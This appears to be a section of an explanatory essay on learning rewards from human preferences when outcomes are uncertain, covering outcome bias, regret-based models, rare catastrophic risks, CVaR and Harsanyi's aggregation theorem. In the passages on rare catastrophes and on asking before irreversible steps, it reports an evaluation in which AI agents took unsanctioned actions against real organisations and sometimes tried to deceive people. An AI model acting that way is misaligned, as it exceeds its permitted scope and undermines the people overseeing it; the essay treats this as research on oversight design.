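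For the same extra time, the developer could collect a stated payment with each of the 10,000 comparisons. The payments would show how large each improvement is and make improvements comparable across prompts, which 500 yes/no answers could not do. The gambles would be more useful for testing whether rewards fitted to those payments predict what raters choose when the outcome is uncertain.

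## What changes when people judge an agent's action with uncertain outcomes?

People know the odds when they answer a question about a gamble. When they judge an agent's action, they usually see a recording of what the agent did and how it turned out, but nobody tells them what else could have happened. They can judge the result or the choice given the possible results, and these judgments can conflict.

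In the earlier disk-space example, suppose a coding agent writes a clean-up command. It can run the command untested, or first do a dry run, which takes a few minutes and lists the files the command would delete. Without the dry run, there is a 10% chance the command destroys work the user needs. In one recording, the agent skips the dry run and, by luck, deletes nothing of value.

Suppose a quick success has a utility of 1, a success after a dry run 0.98, and lost work 0. The untested command has an expected utility of 0.90, so the agent should do the dry run. But a rater who compares only the results will prefer the recording in which the untested command happened to work, because the user got the same free space sooner.

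### How training on outcomes rewards the risk

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a quick success to a slower one, and 99% prefer a slower success to lost work. If they compare randomly chosen recordings of the two actions, they choose the untested command's recording 63% of the time, because the command usually does no damage. A reward model that scores the commands without access to their results will give the untested command a reward about 0.54 higher than the dry run's.

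Giving the reward model the results doesn't solve the problem. With lost work at 0, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the slower success at 4.60 and the quick one at 5.44. The untested command then averages 0.9 × 5.44, or 4.90, which is still higher than the slower success's 4.60. The raters' percentages make the step from lost work to a slower success only about five times as large as the step from a slower success to a quick one, while the right utilities would make it 49 times as large.

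### Outcome bias

Raters may judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the same odds in both versions. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average.

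Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, though with a wide margin of error.

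When the odds aren't stated, results can be fair evidence about a choice. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result may suggest the decision-maker knew of a high risk, which is why they gave the students the probabilities. For the coding agent, lost work is ten times as likely if the command's risk is 10% rather than 1%, so a loss is strong evidence of the higher risk. A clean result is almost equally likely either way (90% against 99%), so it is weak evidence of whether the agent was careful. People also tend to overestimate how predictable a known result was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. A rater who sees lost work may therefore overestimate the risk and also blame the agent for bad luck.

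### Three accounts of what a comparison expresses

A developer who fits a reward model has to assume what raters are comparing, and the usual assumption is summed reward, the total of the rewards within each recording. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret instead, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds a third account, change in expected return, which measures how much better or worse the agent's prospects became over the recording, including the rewards it collected.

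Write V(s) for the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) for the expected total if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Without discounting, the definitions are:

summed reward = sum of r

change in expected return = sum of r + V(end) − V(start)

regret = sum over the steps of V(s) − Q(s, a)

Raters should prefer a higher summed reward, a higher change in expected return or a lower regret. Each quantity can go into the same logistic formula. In the disk-space example, V(start) is 0.98, because the dry run is the best action:

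| Recording | Summed reward | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested command, nothing lost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Untested command, work lost | 0 | −0.98 | 0.08 |
| Dry run, nothing lost | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

A rater who judges by regret prefers the dry run to the lucky recording. If the developer assumes that she judges by summed reward, the reward model will learn that she prefers slower successes to quicker ones. That happens to encourage the right action here, but it could also make the agent waste time on tasks where nothing can go wrong.

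Summed reward and change in expected return agree in this table because every recording starts in the same state and runs to the end of the task. They can disagree when a recording stops early. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that has just escaped with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because it has lost no reward yet, but its prospects are much worse.

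### Tunnels and sheep

Regret and change in expected return disagree only when chance affects what happens. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle on a grid, where the path with the best outcome isn't the one with the best decisions. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it meets a sheep, which ends the trip. Entering a tunnel sends it to another tunnel at random, and one tunnel has a sheep on it.

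Suppose the vehicle is 10 moves from its destination, so driving there is worth 40 points. It could instead spend one move entering a tunnel with two equally likely exits. One exit is one move from the destination, for a total of 48, and the other has the sheep, for a total of −51. The tunnel is worth −1.5 points on average, so entering it has a regret of 41.5.

If the vehicle comes out near the destination, its expected return has risen from 40 to 48, a change of 8. Driving has a change of 0 and a regret of 0. A rater who goes by change in expected return therefore prefers the lucky tunnel, and one who goes by regret prefers driving. In general,

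change in expected return = luck − regret

where luck is the difference between how each action turned out and its expected value. Here it is 48 − (−1.5), or 49.5, and subtracting the regret of 41.5 leaves 8. If the tunnel always led to the good exit, there would be no luck, and both accounts would favour the tunnel.

### What a developer can infer from each account

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret, covering every pair of fragments of a given length, are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the rater's. This holds with or without random errors in the comparisons. Fragments containing only best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked fragments show the best actions in each state.

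Error-free comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this because, like the warfarin answers, they show only the order of the results. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some positive amount or losing 10. The risky action is better only if the win is more than 10, but a win of 9 leads to the same comparisons as a win of 11. Comparisons based on change in expected return have the same weakness, because they also depend on how the gamble turned out.

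A rater who judges by regret ranks the risky action above the safe one if the win is worth 11 and below it if the win is worth 9, whether the risky action wins or loses. Knox and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory because she is comparing lotteries over results. Her judgment is in effect an answer to a question about gambles, with odds she supplies herself.

The rater's answer, like any answer about a single gamble, gives only a bound, so it may not show what to do if the odds change. The theorem also assumes that the rater already knows which actions are best. A developer who uses an agent because people can't easily judge its options shouldn't rely on that assumption.

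Random errors in people's choices don't always make it possible to recover the best policy from comparisons based on summed reward either. Knox and colleagues compare fragments of equal length, so adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the probability of choosing either fragment. But it can change the best policy. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 makes it gain 1 per step, so it does best by avoiding the goal. Skalse and colleagues got a more favourable result for noisy comparisons partly because they allowed fragments of different lengths.

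### Which account do people follow?

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rewards in a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing would give 0.69). This suggests that people consider where the vehicle is at the end of a recording. But the game involved no chance, so regret and change in expected return made identical predictions, and the result can't show whether people ignore luck.

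Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same game to test whether the wording of the question changes how well people's answers match summed reward or regret. Nine people answered each wording. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes", rather than which path people preferred, raised agreement with summed reward from 55% to 65%. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" left agreement with regret almost unchanged, at 69% compared with 70% for the preference question.

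The current version of their paper, from April 2026, includes an experiment with random tunnels. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it. The researchers assigned ten people to each of three questions and asked everyone to judge 50 pairs of paths:

| Question | Intended account |
|---|---|
| Which path do you prefer? | none (control) |
| Which path reflects better decision-making? | regret |
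| Which path do you prefer to start with? | change in expected return |

Neither special wording made people's answers fit its intended account significantly better. The "start with" question did significantly shift answers towards regret, which was unintended. By a simple count, the "decision-making" group's answers matched regret less often than the control group's (61% against 66%), but this difference wasn't significant.

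Only ten people answered each question, and the statistical tests compared individual pairs of paths, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect on the results. The experiment gives a developer little reason to think that asking raters about decision-making will make them ignore luck.

Training had clearer effects. After Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate regret in the game without tunnels, their judgments agreed with regret 75% of the time, compared with 69% in the control group. But when people trained on one game and then judged another, training in regret made no difference, while training in summed reward still did. The regret group found it harder to concentrate, although they agreed more with the method they had learned.

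Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgments of both summed reward and regret. Winning a lottery gives a higher summed reward than losing, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret. A developer could ask raters which final disk state they prefer, and separately which command they would have wanted the agent to run. Stopping the recording before the command finishes would keep the outcome from biasing the second answer.

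### Simulated raters who are sensitive to risk

Even a rater who judges the choice may not weigh the possible results by their probabilities. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each action 50 times in each scene and recorded features such as progress, distance from pedestrians and collisions. They treated the 50 results as the action's lottery.

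Simulated raters then compared these lotteries. Some followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or more extreme ones. One learner assumed expected utility, while another estimated the rewards and the prospect-theory parameters together. The researchers measured how much worse each learner's chosen actions were than the rater's choices. Each learner did better with the raters that matched its assumptions. Estimating the extra parameters made learning less efficient when raters followed expected utility.

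No human subjects took part. The researchers gave one learner the right general form of model for each simulated rater, so its advantage shows how much a correct model could help, but not whether prospect theory describes people watching robots. The raters had access to all 50 results, while a person who watches one recording sees only one. Learners were scored against the rater's own choice, so they could do well by copying her tendency to overweight collisions. A developer who regards that tendency as an error would want to know whether the learned rewards also lead to good actions under the true probabilities.

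### Beliefs about the agent

Regret and change in expected return both assume that the agent will act as well as possible after the recording ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace this assumption with the rater's belief about how well the agent will act. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates the car might teach it to take the cliff road when it can't do so safely.

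They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences by showing people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed responses from 46 people per group.

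People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers used only extremely confident answers, which may have removed careless ones but also excluded cases where people were unsure.

People who saw the crash also described the car's abilities less favourably, which supports the explanation based on beliefs. But a crash video could also make accidents seem worse, or make people give a known risk more weight. The preferences alone aren't enough to tell these effects apart.

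A simulation showed how mistaken beliefs about how often an agent acts randomly could affect its training. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs and took a random action some fraction of the time. When it acted randomly half the time, labels based on the correct rate gave an average return of −7.36, and labels based on the belief that it never acted randomly gave −8.45. When it never acted randomly, labels based on the correct belief gave 7.92, and labels based on the belief that it did so half the time gave 3.47. But when it acted randomly 10% of the time, labels based on the mistaken belief that it never did gave 3.11, while those based on the correct rate gave only 1.47.

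Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative recordings of the current agent before they give preferences. A developer who left out recordings of failures could push raters towards riskier choices.

### Separating utilities, weights and beliefs

Suppose a rater would accept a dry run of up to 20 minutes to avoid the untested command. If the cost of waiting is proportional to the time, her answer means that

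20 = w(q) × L

Here q is the chance of lost work that she has in mind, w(q) is the weight she gives it, and L is the wait that would be as bad as losing the work. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Believed chance | Weight | Wait as bad as the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is very bad | 10% | 0.10 | 200 minutes |
| She overweights the chance | 10% | 0.17 | 118 minutes |
| She overestimates the chance | 40% | 0.40 | 50 minutes |

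The weight of 0.17 comes from Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses. At the true 10% risk, the dry run is worth a wait of up to 20 minutes in the first case, about 12 in the second and 5 in the third. If it takes 10 minutes, the agent should do it only in the first two cases. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which case is correct, because they determine only the product of the weight and L.

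A developer could separate the explanations with further questions. She could measure the rater's belief by asking, "If this agent ran the command for 100 users, how many would permanently lose work they needed?" An answer of 40 would reveal the mistaken belief. The rater should answer before seeing the result, so that hindsight doesn't affect her estimate. The question should also be about the agent and not only the command, since the rater may expect the agent to notice a mistake and restore the files.

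To measure L, the developer could ask how long the rater would wait to avoid losing the same work for certain. To measure the weight, the developer could then repeat the original question with the odds stated, as Baron and Hershey did. If the rater accepts the stated 10% and still tolerates a 20-minute dry run, the weight is 20 divided by her value of L. If L is 118 minutes, the weight is 0.17. If L is 50 minutes and her limit falls from 20 minutes to 5 once she knows the odds, the weight is 0.1, which matches the stated probability, so her original limit was too high because she had overestimated the odds.

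These questions depend on the rater believing the stated odds and the developer knowing them. The developer could estimate the odds by running the command on copies of test systems, much as Tung and colleagues ran each robot action 50 times. With 50 runs, the estimate of a 10% risk would have a standard error of about four percentage points. If the risk were 1%, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no losses in 50 runs.

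## How can people give feedback on actions that are rarely catastrophic?

A 1% risk of disaster probably won't show up in 50 rollouts (separate runs) of an action. If a developer shows 50 rollouts to each rater, about 60.5% of the raters will see no disaster (0.99⁵⁰), 30.6% will see exactly one, which makes the risk look like 2%, and 8.9% will see more than one. The raters' average impression of the risk is correct, but if they vote on whether the action is safe, the majority will say yes because they never saw it go wrong.

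If the risk of disaster is 1 in 100, the developer would need 299 rollouts for a 95% chance that at least one ends in disaster. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000, which is more recordings than any rater will watch.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, covers an evaluation in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the overall rate, a rater who watched ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing no such action.

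AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and can't say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. The 8.2% is therefore a rate of unsanctioned action in one unusual test, not a rate of catastrophe. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents reused material that earlier ones left behind.

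A rater has to recognise the problem as well as sample a run that contains it. AISI's general security monitoring raised the first alarm, and staff then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading. A rater who saw only whether each agent had solved the challenge would have missed the unsanctioned actions.

### Described and experienced risks

A developer who knows the risk could tell raters, for example, that an action destroys someone's work one time in 100. But people respond differently to a risk they read about than to one they learn from examples.

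In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between gambles with small real payoffs. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, clicked each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then chose one to play for money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

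The certain loss is like a precaution that always takes some time, and the gamble is like skipping it. The Bradley-Terry formula would score the precaution 0.58 higher than skipping it based on the first group's choices, and 0.94 lower based on the second group's. A reward model could therefore learn to score the same precaution above or below skipping it, depending on how the developer presented the choice.

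Sampling error explains part of the difference. The students typically drew only 15 outcomes in total per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. Average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

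Fox and Hadar (2006) suggested that sampling error caused the difference. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

The wider evidence supports a smaller effect that sampling error doesn't fully explain. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices between described gambles differed from choices between sampled ones by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap rose to about 20 points when one option was safe. When both were risky, it almost disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. It remained in five of six problems when people's samples closely matched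 the true probabilities.

People therefore tend to give small probabilities too much weight in their choices when they read them, and too little when they learn them by sampling. It is unclear how large this difference would be for a real catastrophe, because the rarest outcome in Hertwig and colleagues' problems had a probability of 2.5% and the largest possible loss was worth 64 cents.

### How bad is the catastrophe?

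Suppose an agent clears disk space on a hospital's servers. In outcome A, it finishes within minutes. In outcome B, an engineer approves every deletion and the job takes a day. In outcome C, the agent deletes one person's work. In outcome K, the catastrophe, it erases the patient records and all their backups. Let u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.9 and u(C) = 0.

The developer asks a rater to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives K with probability q and A otherwise. If the rater is indifferent and follows expected utility, then

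0.9 = (1 − q) × 1 + q × u(K)

u(K) = 1 − 0.1/q

The table also gives u(K) after the earlier correction for prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and B as the reference point:

| Chance of K at which the rater is indifferent | u(K) under expected utility | u(K) after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −9 | −0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −99 | −4.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −999 | −24.6 |

A rater who doesn't distinguish clearly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 could therefore change the measured utility by a factor of ten. A small error in u(B) also matters. If u(B) is really 0.95, indifference at 1 in 10,000 gives −499 instead of −999. If 99 raters answer 1 in 10,000 and one mistakenly answers 1 in 100, using their average probability gives about −500, while using the median still gives −999.

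The correction is far larger here than for the warfarin question, mainly because of probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman's formula weights a 1-in-10,000 chance of a loss at 0.0017, about 17 times its probability. Correcting only for weighting would move u(K) from −999 to about −56, while correcting only for loss aversion would move it to about −440.

When u(K) is −24.6, the agent should prefer the fast method whenever the risk of K is below about 1 in 256. The rater said she would accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the correction would let the agent take up to about 39 times the risk she would accept.

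This is a weak basis for overruling her. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is far outside the range where Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a good approximation. Tung and colleagues combined the same parameters with the economist Drazen Prelec's weighting function instead. With that function and a loss parameter of 0.69, u(K) becomes −3.6. Nobody estimated these parameters for Prelec's function, so −3.6 isn't a better estimate, but the change shows how much the result depends on the formula.

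### Asking easier questions

Telling raters the risk of a catastrophe avoids the error that comes from estimating it from a sample of outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues' results show that describing the risk can change the majority's answer. But the developer must know the risk, and it takes about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The risk may also change outside the test environment. A developer choosing between two trained models can describe the risks of both. Wulff and colleagues' results suggest that whether raters see a description or a sample matters less when neither option is safe.

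The developer may be able to estimate a very small risk by breaking it into stages. Suppose 1 command in 100 targets the wrong folder, safeguards miss 1 in 10 of those commands, and the backups fail in 1 in 10 of the remaining cases. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000, but the developer can estimate each stage's rate with far fewer runs than measuring the overall risk directly would take. The developer has to measure each rate in cases where the earlier failures have already happened, because one fault might disable both the safeguards and the backups.

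Chaining does something similar for the utilities. The developer adds two harms between C and K, such as the loss of a department's files (D) and a week-long shutdown of the hospital's computers (E). Suppose the rater gives three answers:

- C for certain is as good as a 10% chance of D, otherwise A
- D for certain is as good as a 10% chance of E, otherwise A
- E for certain is as good as a 10% chance of K, otherwise A

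Each harm is then ten times as far below A as the previous one. The utilities of D, E and K are −9, −99 and −999. The rater never has to think about a probability below 10%. Robinson and colleagues took the same approach in their seizure study.

Chaining multiplies errors. If the rater answers 12% instead of 10% each time, u(K) becomes about −578, and if she answers 8%, it becomes about −1,950. Chaining also doesn't remove probability weighting. Applying the prospect theory correction at each link moves u(K) from −999 to −22.4, almost as far as for the direct question. But the correction now relies on decision weights at 10% and 90%, for which there is much better evidence. If the chained and direct estimates still differed greatly after correction, that would suggest the correction is wrong.

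The developer could avoid asking raters about gambles by estimating the catastrophe's probability and harm separately. Test data or specialists would provide the probability, and raters would judge only the harm. For example, a rater might say that erasing the patient records is as bad as 1,000 separate cases of one person losing their work. If such losses add up, K is 1,000 times as far below A as C is, so u(K) is again −999.

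This question involves no small probabilities, so probability weighting can't affect the answer. In the experiments with money, direct judgments of strength of preference agreed with choices between gambles once those choices were corrected for weighting. But those experiments didn't involve disasters, and a rater may pick 1,000 only because it is a large round number. She could check her answer by comparing K with 100 and 10,000 losses. She may also think that 1,000 scattered losses and one hospital's disaster differ in kind, in which case no number of losses would be a good substitute.

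### Separate scores and hard limits

Raters could score the severity of any harm separately from the agent's helpfulness. Ordinary comparisons don't record how bad each harm is, but these scores would. Separate scores would also let specialists judge harms while ordinary users judge helpfulness.

The developer still has to combine the scores. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can replace several such rewards. They required the single reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. They proved that if any single reward can do this, some weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. If the developer chooses a weighted sum, the weight on severity determines how much helpfulness is worth a given risk of catastrophe. Separate scores therefore make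 the trade-off explicit but don't provide u(K).

A hard limit avoids setting this weight. The developer picks the most helpful policy among those whose risk of catastrophe is below, say, 1 in 10,000. Suppose three policies have the following scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Risk of catastrophe per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.99 | 1.1 |

Under the limit, Y ranks first, X second and Z last. No fixed penalty for risk can produce this order, because ranking Y above X requires a penalty of less than 0.25 for each extra catastrophe per 10,000 uses, but ranking X above Z requires more than about 0.32. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can't express this kind of objective except in special cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit. Developers can instead use existing training algorithms designed for constraints.

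The limit allows 0.9 catastrophes per 10,000 uses but not 1.1, and it treats 0.5 and 0.9 as equally acceptable. It also stays the same whatever the action would achieve. The rater accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 to save a day's work, but she might accept a higher one to restore a failing system in intensive care. The developer must also specify the period that the limit covers. If the risks are independent, an agent with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in 1,000 actions.

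### Giving more weight to the worst cases

A developer can also train an agent to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. For a result X,

CVaR = the maximum over b of b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α

Here E means the probability-weighted average, and the best b marks the boundary of the worst cases. Suppose the fast method has a 1% chance of K, u(K) is −9 and α is 5%. The expected utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as for B. For CVaR, the worst 5% of cases are the 1% that end in K and another 4% that end in A. Their average utility is 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1, so the agent should clearly choose B.

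With α at 5%, CVaR multiplies the probability of the catastrophe in this example by 1/α, or 20, so the result still depends on u(K). With a risk of 1 in 10,000, the fast method has a CVaR of −1 if u(K) is −999 and 0.95 if u(K) is −24.6, so it is worse than B only in the first case. CVaR also resembles the overweighting that the prospect theory correction removes. A developer who corrects the rater's answer and then uses CVaR at this α restores most of the extra weight, so she should have a reason for wanting the agent to be more cautious than the corrected utilities imply.

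CVaR also magnifies errors in the estimated risk. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives an example where the result is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is no larger than α, CVaR is 1 − p/α. With α at 5%, a true risk of 1% gives a CVaR of 0.8. A developer who sees no failures in 50 rollouts and estimates the risk as zero would calculate a CVaR of 1, which is 0.2 too high. The same mistake raises the ordinary average by only 0.01.

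Ni and Lai mainly study the effect of someone flipping some of the raters' labels. They prove an upper limit on how far an algorithm's choices fall short of the best policy during training. The part of this limit due to flipped labels is proportional to C/α, where C is the maximum number of flips, while the main part due to ordinary noise is proportional to 1/√α. Moving from the ordinary average (α = 1) to the worst 5% (α = 0.05) therefore multiplies the first part by 20 and the second by about 4.5.

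Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons involving features whose value is still uncertain, which limits how far one false label can change the estimated reward. In simulations with 20 of 6,000 labels flipped and α at 20%, its total shortfall was about half that of a version without this weighting. A version that ignored the possibility of flips sometimes had a smaller shortfall still, but when there were many flips, its range of plausible rewards often excluded the true one. The simulations used a simple two-step task and no human raters.

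This method could help with a limited number of careless or malicious raters. It wouldn't help much if most raters gave the wrong label because their 50 rollouts contained no disaster. The number of false labels would then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, making the guarantee useless.

### Asking for help before irreversible steps

An agent could also stop and ask a person before doing anything it can't undo. Raters would then judge whether it should have asked, which they can do without seeing the outcome or estimating a tiny probability. In the hospital example, they might agree that the agent should always ask before deleting the last backup, even if they disagree about how bad K would be.

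Whether an action is irreversible depends on what the agent could still do afterwards, as well as on what has happened so far. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express the rule that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments. A developer could list the deletions that have no backup on a particular server, but on an unfamiliar system the agent would have to work out which steps it could reverse, and it might be wrong.

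Asking also takes people's time. Suppose each request lowers utility by 0.01 and the risk of K is 1 in 10,000. If u(K) is −999, a reviewer who catches every catastrophe raises utility by an average of 0.1 per request, so asking is worthwhile even if she catches only a little over 10% of them. If u(K) is −24.6, even a perfect reviewer raises it by only 0.0026, which is less than the 0.01 lost by asking. A rule that requires asking before every irreversible step avoids this calculation but may lead to many unnecessary requests.

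AISI says that human review and ordinary security practice helped stop the worst outcomes in its tests, but that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Some of the agents' unsanctioned actions were attempts to deceive people, so a developer can't assume that an agent will ask for approval or be honest when it does. The reviewer needs independent information about the proposed step, and the system should block the step until she approves it.

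Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. Someone who approves 50 deletions without incident has seen the same kind of misleading sample as the rater who watched 50 safe rollouts. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment by Barron and Erev in which people also underweighted rare events when they made repeated choices and saw the results. Reviewers might start approving requests without reading them, or rate the agent lower for asking. A developer could mix simulated harmful requests in with the real ones to measure how many the reviewers catch and to remind them what a harmful request looks like.

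## Would gamble answers meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem?

People who use the same model value its responses differently, so a developer has to combine many people's utilities into one reward. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which the combined utility must be a weighted sum. His theorem concerns a group of people and a planner, who ranks lotteries on the group's behalf. For a reward model, the planner is the developer. The theorem has three premises:

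- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility.
- The planner's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy expected utility.
- Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too.

Economists call the third premise Pareto indifference. If all three hold, then for every lottery L

U(L) = c + w1 × u1(L) + … + wn × un(L)

Here U is the planner's utility, u1 to un are the individual utilities, and c is a constant. The weights w1 to wn are the same for every lottery.

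### Why the planner has to add

Suppose two raters judge responses to the warfarin question. Rosa thinks B, the safe but thin answer, is nearly as good as A, the excellent one. Jon thinks B is much closer to C, the dangerous one. D is a fourth response, slightly less complete than A.

| Response | Rosa | Jon | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
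| D | 0.95 | 0.65 | ? |

The planner's utility for each of A, B and C is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, with a weight of 0.5 on each rater. The same weights work for any lottery over these responses, because Rosa, Jon and the planner each value a lottery by averaging their utilities for its responses, using the same probabilities. A 40% chance of B, with C otherwise, is worth 0.36 to Rosa, 0.12 to Jon and 0.24 to the planner, which is half of 0.36 plus half of 0.12.

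Nothing so far has depended on Pareto indifference. Two weights and a constant can match any three values the planner might choose, as long as Rosa and Jon disagree about B. But both raters find D exactly as good as an even chance of A or B, so Pareto indifference requires the planner to do the same. D must therefore be worth 0.8, which is also what the weighted sum gives. Without Pareto indifference, the planner could value D at 0.2, and then no weights would fit all four responses.

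The general proof follows the same steps. Pareto indifference means that the planner's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of individual utilities it produces. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's utility and the planner's utility in the same proportion. The planner's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

### What makes the weights positive

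The conditions so far allow a negative weight. If the planner values B at 0.95 instead of 0.6, the weights that fit A, B and C are about 1.08 for Rosa and −0.08 for Jon. This planner prefers B for certain to a gamble with a 92% chance of A and an 8% chance of C, although both raters prefer the gamble.

A stronger premise, the strong Pareto condition, rules this out. Greaves uses it to state the theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner must agree, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the planner must strictly prefer it. In the example, the planner's value for B must then lie strictly between Jon's 0.3 and Rosa's 0.9, and both weights are positive.

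Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, deliberately assumes only Pareto indifference, so that if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the planner can prefer the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. A developer with some malicious raters might want the same freedom.

### Do rewards from ordinary comparisons qualify?

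Suppose a developer fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each rater's ordinary comparisons. The difference between two responses' rewards measures how consistently the rater chooses one over the other. For the reward to count as a utility in Harsanyi's theorem, its expected value would also have to predict her choices between gambles, and none of her answers tests this.

The difference can decide which response wins. Suppose Rosa and Jon also compare three cover letters. Rosa likes the formal one best, Jon likes the friendly one best, and both put the vague one last:

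| Letter | Rosa | Jon | Sum | Rosa, squared | Sum with Rosa squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Friendly | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring Rosa's numbers keeps her ranking, with her best letter still at 1 and her worst at 0, so her error-free comparisons fit both scales equally well. But squaring changes which letter has the highest sum, from the friendly letter to the formal one.

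Asking Rosa whether she would rather have the friendly letter for certain or a gamble with an even chance of the formal or the vague one would settle the matter. If she takes the friendly letter, its utility to her is at least 0.5. With equal weights on these scales, the friendly letter beats the formal one whenever that utility is above 0.5.

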